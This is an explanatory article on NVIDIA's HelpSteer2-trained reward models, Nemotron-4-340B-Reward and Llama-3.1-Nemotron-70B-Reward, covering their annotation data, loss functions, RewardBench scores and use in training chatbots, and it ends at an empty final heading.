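# NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models: Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward

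## What the two reward models are and the human ratings behind them

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward are open reward models from NVIDIA. A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality with one or more numbers. NVIDIA released the first in June 2024 and the second in October 2024, and each led RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, when it was released. NVIDIA trained both on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which about 1,000 people in the United States rated responses to about 10,000 prompts.

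Developers use reward models because people can usually recognise a good answer but can't write down a formula for one. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench* (2024), developers fit a reward model to human judgements of answers, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the chatbot being trained is the policy model. The policy model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. PPO and REINFORCE are two algorithms for the reinforcement learning step, and both use reward scores for responses that the policy model has just generated. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no fresh responses because it trains the policy model directly on preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses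 to the same prompt, with the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected.

The scores are also useful outside reinforcement learning. A developer can generate N responses to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N sampling), or score a large batch of machine-written training examples and discard the low-scoring ones. NVIDIA promoted the 340B model mainly as a filter for training examples written by its chatbot Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct.

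### The two releases

| | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2024 | October 2024 |
| Parameters | about 340 billion | about 70 billion |
| Base model | Nemotron-4-340B-Base (NVIDIA) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Meta) |
| Licence | NVIDIA Open Model License | Llama 3.1 licence and use policy |
| Human labels | HelpSteer2 ratings | HelpSteer2 ratings and preference labels |
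| Output | five attribute scores, typically 0 to 4 | one number, no fixed range |

The NVIDIA licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the 340B model and its outputs, including commercially and, according to NVIDIA, without attribution. The dataset has a similarly permissive licence, CC-BY-4.0. These licences mattered to companies because many rival preference datasets relied on judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the terms of use of such models forbid using their outputs to build competitors. The hardware required still limits who can run the 340B model. The model card for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* lists sixteen data-centre GPUs for running it at 16-bit precision. Both models accept conversations of up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments).

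Only the 340B model is multi-attribute. It returns separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the five qualities that the HelpSteer2 annotators rated. For users who want a single number, NVIDIA recommends a weighted sum:

score = 0.30 × helpfulness + 0.74 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

A response rated 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity, scores 6.28. Raising only the verbosity rating to 4 lowers the score to 5.62.

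The 70B model returns one number, and NVIDIA warns that it is comparable only between responses to the same prompt. The reason is mathematical. The 340B model is a regression reward model, meaning that its training target is the rating people gave to a single response, so a helpfulness score near 3 stands for "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. The 70B model combines that approach with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose only training target is to score the chosen response of a pair above the rejected one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends on their rewards r like this:

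P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Training therefore does not tie a given score to a given level of quality. On the responses in RewardBench, the 70B model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. A developer can use the 340B model's scores, but not the 70B model's, to keep every response above a fixed standard.

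### How RewardBench works

RewardBench consists of 2,985 preference pairs. The reward model scores the two responses of each pair separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. Guessing would win half the time. Lambert and colleagues sorted the pairs into four categories:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets a good answer to an everyday request against a clearly worse one, often from a weaker chatbot.
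- Chat-Hard (456 pairs) has the responses that are hardest to tell apart, including trick questions and rejected responses that read well but answer a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740 pairs) rewards a preference for refusing dangerous requests. It also has 250 pairs that go the other way, where the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word and the right choice is the response that answers.
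- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct solutions against faulty ones, in 447 mathematics problems and 984 programming tasks.

NVIDIA's quoted overall score is the unweighted mean of the four category accuracies: 92.0 for the 340B model and 94.1 for the 70B model. Because the categories differ in size, one Chat pair moves the overall score about four times as far as an average Reasoning pair. Lambert and colleagues' final score also included, at half weight, a fifth category called Prior Sets, which consists of test sets from older preference datasets. NVIDIA leaves it out, arguing that its labels are noisy and that it favours models trained on the matching training sets.

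Of the 456 pairs in Chat-Hard, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test set built to fool language models that act as judges. In those pairs, the rejected response often misses the instruction altogether. NVIDIA's researchers describe Chat-Hard as a test of telling a great response from a good one, which slightly overstates the quality of the rejected responses.

### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

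HelpSteer2 followed HelpSteer, a dataset from November 2023 with about 10,000 prompts and four responses to each. A single 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and one person rated each of them. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used two responses per prompt instead of four and focused on having several people rate each one.

Wang, Dong and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2* that over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users post their conversations. The rest were NVIDIA's own, mostly business tasks such as summarising a document or extracting facts from it. The researchers kept only the users' side of the ShareGPT conversations because the licence on ChatGPT's replies was doubtful. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code because the annotators could not judge either. They grouped the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across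 them. They also sampled across five levels of complexity, giving the highest level double weight. About 29% of the samples are conversations with several turns, in which an in-house model wrote replies to replace ChatGPT's.

Each prompt got two responses from different sources. Three generations of NVIDIA models wrote 86.2% of the responses, Mixtral-8x7B (an open model from the French company Mistral) wrote 7.9%, and human writers wrote the remaining 5.9%. The researchers chose NVIDIA models that ranged from 8 to 340 billion parameters and had different kinds of training, because they wanted more variety than the one model behind HelpSteer could offer.

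About 1,000 US-based annotators, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, rated the responses. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on every attribute. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better response would get a clearly better score.

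Filtering then removed about half of all annotations. When a response had more than three ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and removed the work of annotators it distrusted or who kept disagreeing with the others. Finally, NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. This left 10,681 prompts with 21,362 rated responses, split 95% for training and 5% for validation.

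### The five attributes

The annotators' guidelines spell out every point on every scale. In short:

- Helpfulness is overall quality. A 4 is completely in the spirit of the request, and a 0 misses its essence.
- Correctness covers both truth and completeness. A 4 has no false or misleading statement and no necessary detail missing.
- Coherence is clarity and self-consistency, including whether the response repeats or contradicts itself.
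- Complexity runs from language a child could follow (0) to the professional vocabulary of a lawyer or a doctor (4).
- Verbosity is length relative to what the prompt called for, from as short as possible (0) to particularly long or wordy (4).

A higher score means a better response only for the first three attributes. Complexity and verbosity describe style, and a 4 may be wrong for the request. NVIDIA's model card defines complexity as the intellectual depth needed to write the response, but under the guidelines, annotators judged it mostly by vocabulary and sentence structure, so the score reflects those features more than depth.

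In one worked example from the guidelines, the prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence giving the same answer gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity, so seven extra words are enough to lower the helpfulness score by a point. In another example, a response tells a user with eczema that body and soul may be tainted and recommends spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because it is nonsense but easy to read.

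### How far the annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

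| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Annotator agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, probably in part because the ratings improved. During the project, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified the guidelines on awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. But part of the rise came from discarding disagreements. That was the only change in the last step, from 0.706 to 0.791, and the step before it combined clearer guidelines with keeping the three closest ratings and removing annotators who disagreed too often. The final figure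 therefore measures how consistent the remaining labels are, and two new annotators rating a new response would very likely agree less than that.

The filtering still makes sense for training a reward model, since a model learns little from contradictory labels. But it also means the model is trained on fewer of the responses that reasonable people rate differently.

Correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement in HelpSteer2. Their correlation is 0.943, so each accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.853 in the original HelpSteer, and Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to better response models. Nearly every response is now coherent, so correctness separates good responses from bad ones. The definitions must also contribute, since "correct" includes doing everything the prompt asked. Whatever the cause, the five attributes together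 provide much less information than five independent ratings would.

Verbosity barely correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2, at 0.060, down from 0.256 in HelpSteer. This is good for training a reward model, because such models often score long responses highly just for being long, and these ratings do little to encourage that.

### The preference labels of October 2024

The same annotation project had produced a second set of labels, which NVIDIA held back until it had the resources to test their value. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released them with the 70B model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating both responses, each annotator said which was better, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Annotators could declare both responses invalid, but otherwise they had to choose one, because the researchers wanted them to consider small differences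 carefully.

Annotators were to choose between responses first by how well they followed the instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity. If everything else was equal, they were to prefer the shorter response. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emission, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The guidelines rate the first response, which follows these instructions, "much better" than the second, which uses capital letters and recommends exercise on the mistaken grounds that breathing harder releases oxygen.

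The researchers coded the choices from −3 to 3, averaged the three most similar ones for each pair and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of pairs where even those three differed by more than 2 points, which left 9,125 pairs according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They also dropped the 22% of these that averaged out to zero, leaving 7,118 for training. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw choices to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar choices and discarded the pairs with wide disagreement, and to 0.878 after they dropped the zeros. This rise came entirely from selection, not from clearer guidelines, which gives some idea of how much selection can raise agreement in the helpfulness ratings too.

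The preference labels mostly reflect the ratings, since the strength of preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. But when the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that a direct comparison picks up differences too fine for a five-point scale. That seems right, but some of the 45.5% may be noise, because three annotators choosing at random between "slightly better" one way and the other would all agree a quarter of the time. The second response also won slightly more often than the first, 41.6% of the time against 36.5%. Stronger models may have happened to supply more of the second responses, or people may favour what they read last.

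### What the data leave out

HelpSteer2 is entirely in English, and all its annotators were in the United States. Its creators acknowledge that this may make it less useful for chatbots with users elsewhere. The annotators also had no coding expertise, and the guidelines required them to skip any task that involved writing or understanding non-trivial code. NVIDIA later filled these gaps with HelpSteer3-Preference, which has over 40,000 samples and uses specialist annotators for code, science and thirteen languages other than English.

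The lack of code in HelpSteer2 affects how to interpret the RewardBench scores, because 984 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs, about a third, test whether a reward model can tell working code from buggy code. HelpSteer2's annotators didn't make that judgement, so any skill the two models have at it must come from their base models or carry over from ratings of ordinary prose.

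## How the models were trained and how they scored on RewardBench

Both reward models started as ordinary language models. Nemotron-4-340B-Base processes text from left to right, and at each token its last layer produces a list of 18,432 numbers that represents the text so far. Normally a final step turns that list into a probability for each of 256,000 possible next tokens. To make the reward model, NVIDIA replaced this step with a linear layer, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). This layer multiplies the list by five sets of weights to produce five numbers, one per attribute. It uses only the list at the token that ends the response, because the model has not processed the whole response before then.

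The models are trained to predict the average rating that annotators gave, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and rating. If a response's average helpfulness rating is 4, a prediction of 2.5 adds 2.25 to the loss and a prediction of 3.5 adds 0.25. Wang and colleagues went through the HelpSteer2 training set twice in batches of 128 responses, for a total of only about 320 updates. They report using 256 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

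### From five scores to one reward

RewardBench and reinforcement learning both need a single number. NVIDIA also trained a smaller reward model in the same way on Meta's Llama 3 70B, and to train chatbots with it the researchers combined three of its scores:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Two responses in the annotators' guidelines show how the formula works. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One response lists about twenty ways, in the wrong format, and breaks off in the middle of a word. The other is the one that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul.

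| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of treatments | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.95 + 2.40 + 1.80 = 6.15 |
| Tainted body and soul | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.65 + 0 + 1.35 = 2.00 |

Correctness accounts for 2.40 of the 4.15 points between them. The split between helpfulness and correctness matters little, because the two ratings measure almost the same thing. This overlap also makes the 340B model's weight of only 0.30 on helpfulness less odd, since its 0.74 weight on correctness rewards much of the same quality.

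Wang and colleagues picked the three weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. To score the Llama 3 70B model on RewardBench itself, they kept these weights and added weights of 0.55 for complexity and −0.40 for verbosity. The 340B weights follow the same pattern. In both formulas, a response that is one point higher on both complexity and verbosity gains only about 0.15, so the formulas mainly favour sophisticated language without extra length.

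Wang and colleagues say they searched for the optimal weights for combining the 340B model's five attribute scores, very probably on RewardBench again. If so, NVIDIA fitted a small part of the scoring system to the test whose results it then reported. Five weights are too few to fit 2,985 pairs individually, so the 92.0 score is likely to be only slightly inflated.

### What the training data contributed

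To find out how much HelpSteer2 itself helped, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on three older datasets: Open Assistant, which comes from volunteers around the world; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of more than 160,000 comparisons; and HelpSteer, NVIDIA's earlier dataset.

| Base model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
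| Nemotron-4 340B, HelpSteer2 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 | 67.7 |

These differences are far too large to be chance, and they are concentrated in certain categories. On Chat, where one response is clearly worse, all four datasets were good enough, and HelpSteer2 had no advantage. On Chat-Hard, the model scored only somewhat better than guessing when trained on the other three datasets, but 80.3 when trained on HelpSteer2. That fits the way NVIDIA collected the ratings, with several annotators per response and the worst disagreements thrown out.

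The researchers used the same training settings for every dataset instead of tuning them for each one, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair to the older datasets. Better settings might have narrowed the ten-point gap to Open Assistant, but they probably wouldn't have closed it.

HelpSteer2 contains almost nothing about safety or code, so the models' high scores in Safety and Reasoning surprised its creators, who suggest that a sense of factual correctness carries over to mathematics and code, and that helpful answers tend to be safe. The base model must also matter, because switching from Llama 3 70B to Nemotron-4 340B with the same data and method raised the overall score by 3.2 points and the Chat-Hard score by 6.8.

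### The category NVIDIA left out

The 340B model did worst on Prior Sets, where it scored 67.4. A reward model from Cohere scored 78.2, and three versions of GPT-4 scored between 70.9 and 73.6. NVIDIA says rivals scored higher because they had trained on the training portions of the Prior Sets datasets, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Stanford.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the table above suggests it isn't all of it. HH-RLHF is the training set for one portion of Prior Sets, yet Llama 3 70B trained on it scored only 2.3 points higher than the version trained on HelpSteer2. Meta's own chatbot built on Llama 3 70B scored 70.4 when simply asked to judge. Noisy labels are a better reason to discount the category. Wang and colleagues point out that even models trained on the matching data get no more than about 70% right on several of these datasets.

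The 340B model would still have ranked first if Prior Sets had been included, but its lead would have been 0.3 points instead of 1.2. With the category at the half weight that RewardBench used, the 340B model would have scored 89.3, and the second-place model, an open 8-billion-parameter model called ArmoRM, would have scored 89.0.

### Three ways to train on preferences

For the 70B model, NVIDIA added the preference labels, and with them the Bradley–Terry approach. The network is the same except that the linear layer produces one number, the reward r. Training uses the formula for the probability that people prefer one response to another, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choice. If Δ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), then:

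regular loss = −log σ(Δ)

This ignores how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response. HelpSteer2's labels record that as a strength m from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using it. Meta had introduced the first for its Llama 2 models, and the second was new:

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

NVIDIA's (2024) model card for the 70B model includes an example in which the model scores two answers to "What is 1+1?". The correct answer gets −3.28 and the answer 3 gets −4.28, so Δ is 1 and the formula gives the correct answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Under the annotators' guidelines, a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one, so m would be 3. The regular loss on this pair is 0.31, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

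This ranking is correct under all three losses, but training with any of them would still widen the gap. The losses differ in how strongly they widen it and when they stop. The table gives the loss for a strong preference (m = 3) at three gaps. The number in brackets is the slope, which is how fast the loss falls as the gap grows. It determines how strongly the pair affects the model during training.

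| Gap Δ | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |
| 1 (right, but narrowly) | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| 3 (right by a wide gap) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |

The margin loss requires the gap between the two responses' rewards to exceed the annotators' strength of preference, and it keeps widening that gap even when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap. The scaled loss sets no minimum gap and has the same effect as training on a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once, so it concentrates on serious mistakes.

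Wang and colleagues worry that the margin loss of 2.13 could push the model away from a correct prediction. A pair's own loss can't do this, since lowering it always means widening the gap between the two rewards. But it could happen indirectly, if the few training updates go toward widening gaps that are already large enough and the model gets other pairs wrong as a result. The scaled loss probably also helps because annotators make more mistakes when the difference is slight, and it gives those pairs the least weight.

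### The methods compared on the same data

Researchers had argued for years about whether ratings or preferences train better reward models, but the rival models had learned from different prompts and responses. HelpSteer2 has both kinds of label for the same responses. Wang and colleagues used it to train a series of models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with these RewardBench scores:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
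|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
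| The same, with ExPO (the released model) | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best pure Bradley–Terry model are only 0.3 points apart, which is effectively a tie. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

Combining helpfulness ratings with preference pairs worked better than using either alone. The researchers first trained a model to predict the ratings, then trained it further on the preference pairs. Starting from this regression model instead of from scratch raised the scores of all three Bradley–Terry variants by 1.0 to 1.5 points, so that benefit looks solid. It is less certain that the preference labels add anything to the ratings. Only the scaled loss improved on the helpfulness model's score of 93.0, reaching 93.7. The margin loss also scored 93.0, and the regular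 loss scored 92.7.

When the researchers made the second-stage pairs from the helpfulness ratings instead of the preference labels, the model scored 92.9, so a second pass over the same ratings didn't help. When they reversed the order, training on preferences first and ratings second, it scored 92.2. They attribute the result of the reversed order to a mismatch in scale. Bradley–Terry scores can lie far outside the range of the ratings, so the second stage starts with very large errors.

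Filtering out annotator disagreements also seems to have helped. The two-stage model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed widely were included, and to 92.3 when every annotation was counted instead of the closest three.

The researchers used the annotators' written justifications to train a model to write a comparison of the two responses before naming the better one. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, lower than the 90.0 scored by a model trained to name the better response without an explanation. Writing the comparison can also take hundreds of tokens per verdict, while the other model types need only the computation of one token.

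Much of the progress between June and October came from changing the starting model. The five-attribute method scored 88.8 on Llama 3 70B and 92.4 on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was already above the 340B model's score. The new starting model therefore added about 3.6 points, and NVIDIA's later changes to the training method added another 1.7.

The released 70B model scores higher than the 340B model on Chat, Safety and Reasoning, and 1.4 points lower on Chat-Hard, a difference of about six pairs. Many of the RewardBench pairs test something other than human preference, such as whether a program works. NVIDIA therefore overstated the result when it told developers in its announcement that the score of 94.1 means the model picks the response people prefer 94% of the time.

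### Does a separate verbosity score help?

Wang and colleagues argue for NVIDIA's five-attribute design partly on the grounds that a model also trained to predict verbosity can distinguish length from quality, while one trained only to pick the better response may confuse them.

The October results don't support this very well. The helpfulness-only model, which has no verbosity score, beat the five-attribute model by 0.6 points, even though the five-attribute model's weights were chosen to maximize its RewardBench score. The researchers tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute and kept the best combination.

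Predicting verbosity as a separate score does not stop the helpfulness score from rising with length. It only has an effect if someone subtracts the verbosity score, and NVIDIA left verbosity out of the formula it used to train chatbots with the Llama 3 70B reward model.

A simpler explanation is the ratings themselves, since verbosity barely correlates with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's argument may still hold for datasets in which length and quality are more closely correlated. RewardBench is a poor test of this because it doesn't compare answers of equal quality and different length. The five-attribute model scored slightly higher on Chat-Hard, 85.5 against 84.2, but that difference, too, is only about six pairs.

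### Weight extrapolation

The last step from 93.7 to 94.1 involved no training. ExPO, a method that Chujie Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a model before and after a stage of training and moves its weights further in the direction they have already gone. Here the earlier model was the helpfulness regression model and the later one was the two-stage model:

new weights = earlier weights + 1.52 × (later weights − earlier weights)

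If training moved a weight from 0.200 to 0.210, ExPO moves it further, to 0.2152. This assumes that a factor of 1 returns the later model unchanged, as the range NVIDIA searched suggests. The idea is that a short stage of training finds a good direction but doesn't go far enough along it. That is plausible here, because one pass through the 6,766 training pairs takes only about 53 updates, and the researchers found that a second pass led to overfitting.

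Wang and colleagues tested factors from 1.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, got the best result at 1.6, then tested 1.51 to 1.69 in steps of 0.01 and chose 1.52. They don't specify which data they used to compare the factors, but it was probably RewardBench, which they used for their other choices. The advantage of 1.52 looks like noise. Since 1.6 beat 1.5 in the first search and 1.52 beat 1.6 in the second, quality would have to jump between 1.50 and 1.52 for the advantage to be real. It is more likely that the model's ranking of a few pairs happened to flip.

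### How much of the score is tuning

NVIDIA used RewardBench itself to choose which checkpoints (saved copies of a model) to report, according to the appendix on training settings. For each method, the researchers tried three learning rates and saved a checkpoint every ten updates. They scored the three checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, plus the final one, on RewardBench and reported the highest score. Each row of the October table is therefore the best of up to a dozen results. This inflates all the scores somewhat, but it affects the comparison between methods less, since nearly all of them were selected the same way.

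Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeat runs. Given the category sizes, an overall score near 94 has a standard error of about half a point from the random selection of test pairs alone. Models tested on the same pairs share much of that error, so a smaller difference between two of them can still be real.

A later retraining gives a better idea of the noise in training. After NVIDIA submitted the paper, RewardBench's maintainers pointed out that 42 HelpSteer2 prompts shared a seven-word sequence with prompts in the benchmark. Many of these matches were stock openings, such as a request to act as a novelist. The researchers retrained the two-stage model without the 42 prompts, and it scored 93.3 instead of 93.7. They concluded that the overlap hardly mattered, which seems right, but removing 0.4% of the prompts still changed the score as much as ExPO did.

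By that standard, the scaled loss's 1.2-point advantage over the other two is probably real, especially as the scaled loss also scored higher in the two-stage version. The 0.7-point gain from adding preference labels may be real too. The 0.4-point gain from ExPO is too small to rely on, and first place depended on it. The runner-up, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 93.8, so NVIDIA's model would have come second without ExPO, and the version retrained without the overlapping prompts would have tied for third. The Skywork model was also well ahead on Chat-Hard, 91.4 to 85.7, though GPT-4 supplied some of the labels there. A cleaner comparison needs tests that NVIDIA could not have tuned on, such as the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), introduced eight months after the 70B model's release.

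## What happened when reward scores were used to filter data and train chatbots

In June 2024, NVIDIA used the 340B model to filter and rank training data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. In October, it used the 70B model to supply the rewards for training Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The October project is better evidence of what a reward model contributes, because NVIDIA varied the reward model and the training algorithm separately.

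### Building the data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct

Models generated over 98% of the data that NVIDIA used for this chatbot's supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People contributed only about 20,000 examples: 10,000 for fine-tuning and the 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. The HelpSteer2 judgements influenced a much larger set of model-generated examples through the reward model.

NVIDIA had Mixtral-8x7B write synthetic prompts on about 3,000 topics and mixed in real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers had Mixtral answer both kinds of prompt and scored the answers with the 340B reward model. Answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, so the researchers concluded that real requests are harder.

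NVIDIA generated three-turn dialogues by having a chatbot play both user and assistant, with instructions about the user's personality. The reward model scored each dialogue, and NVIDIA discarded those below a fixed threshold. NVIDIA doesn't report the threshold or how many dialogues fell below it.

To build preference pairs, NVIDIA had several intermediate versions of the chatbot answer each prompt. When a program could check the answers, as with mathematics problems or prompts that required three paragraphs, a correct response became the chosen one and an incorrect response the rejected one. For other prompts, NVIDIA first asked a language model twice which response was better, swapping the order, and kept the pair only if the model picked the same response both times. Later, NVIDIA instead ranked responses with the 340B reward model, which was right on 87% of Chat-Hard pairs, compared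 with 54% for the language model judge.

Switching to the reward model was clearly sensible, since the judge's 54% is barely better than guessing. But the judge was weak compared with other available models. In NVIDIA's comparison, three versions of GPT-4 scored between 70% and 75% on the same category, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6%. NVIDIA doesn't name its judge, though licence terms probably ruled out the strongest candidates. A developer free to use Gemini would have gained about 6 points by switching to the reward model, rather than 33.

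### Training on the size of the reward gap

After fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained the chatbot with DPO on 160,000 pairs of responses. DPO only tries to widen the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the researchers saw both probabilities fall as the gap grew, even when the chosen response was good. They added a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen response. This helps only if that response is good, not just better than the rejected one, so they used the reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses wherever they had no checkable answer.

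DPO also ignores how much better the chosen response is. NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), aims for a gap that matches the reward model's scores. It compares two quantities:

a = β × log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

b = η × (reward of chosen − reward of rejected)

Here π is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. So a measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the chosen response, with β setting the scale, and b is the shift that the reward model calls for. With σ as the same S-shaped function that appears in the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is:

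loss = σ(b) × log(σ(b) / σ(a)) + (1 − σ(b)) × log((1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)))

This is zero when a equals b and grows as they move apart. NVIDIA set η to 1, so a reward gap of 0.2 gives a target σ(b) of about 0.55, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. DPO in effect sets the target at 1 for every pair. If a has reached 2 on a pair whose rewards differ by only 0.2, DPO would keep pushing a up, while RPO would bring it back down towards 0.2. NVIDIA wanted to stop the chatbot from unlearning rejected responses that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. The drawback is that RPO relies more on the reward model, which has to get the size of each difference right as well as the order.

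NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, filtered less strictly for quality than the DPO data. The table shows the chatbot's scores after each stage. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo rates answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions about features such as length and format. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

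| Stage | MT-Bench | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code | 6.79 | 46.4 | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| General fine-tuning | 7.99 | 61.4 | 87.9 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 7.90 | 61.7 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.2 | 91.1 | 70.7 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 79.9 | 91.8 | 68.3 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 79.9 | 92.3 | 73.2 |

RPO raised MT-Bench from 7.90 to 8.22 and IFEval from 61.7 to 79.9, mostly in the first round. The reward model may have contributed little to the IFEval gain, because NVIDIA built some of the training prompts from IFEval's own instruction templates, and a program could pick the chosen response for those prompts. The same may be true of the GSM8K gain, since the preference data included GSM8K's training problems with their known answers. MT-Bench is closer to what the reward model was trained to score, and on it the final chatbot scored only 0.23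 points higher than the fine-tuned one.

NVIDIA reports no ablation (a rerun with one component removed or replaced) that isolates how much the reward model contributed to these gains. The pipeline produced a good chatbot, but it might also have done so with a different model scoring the responses.

Human annotators also compared the finished chatbot with GPT-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 136 prompts. The results were roughly even: Nemotron won 28.2% of the comparisons, lost 25.2% and tied the rest. The annotators found 20.1% of Nemotron's answers too long, compared with 25.7% of GPT-4's. The reward model's penalty for verbosity may have contributed to this difference.

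### Which kind of score suits which job

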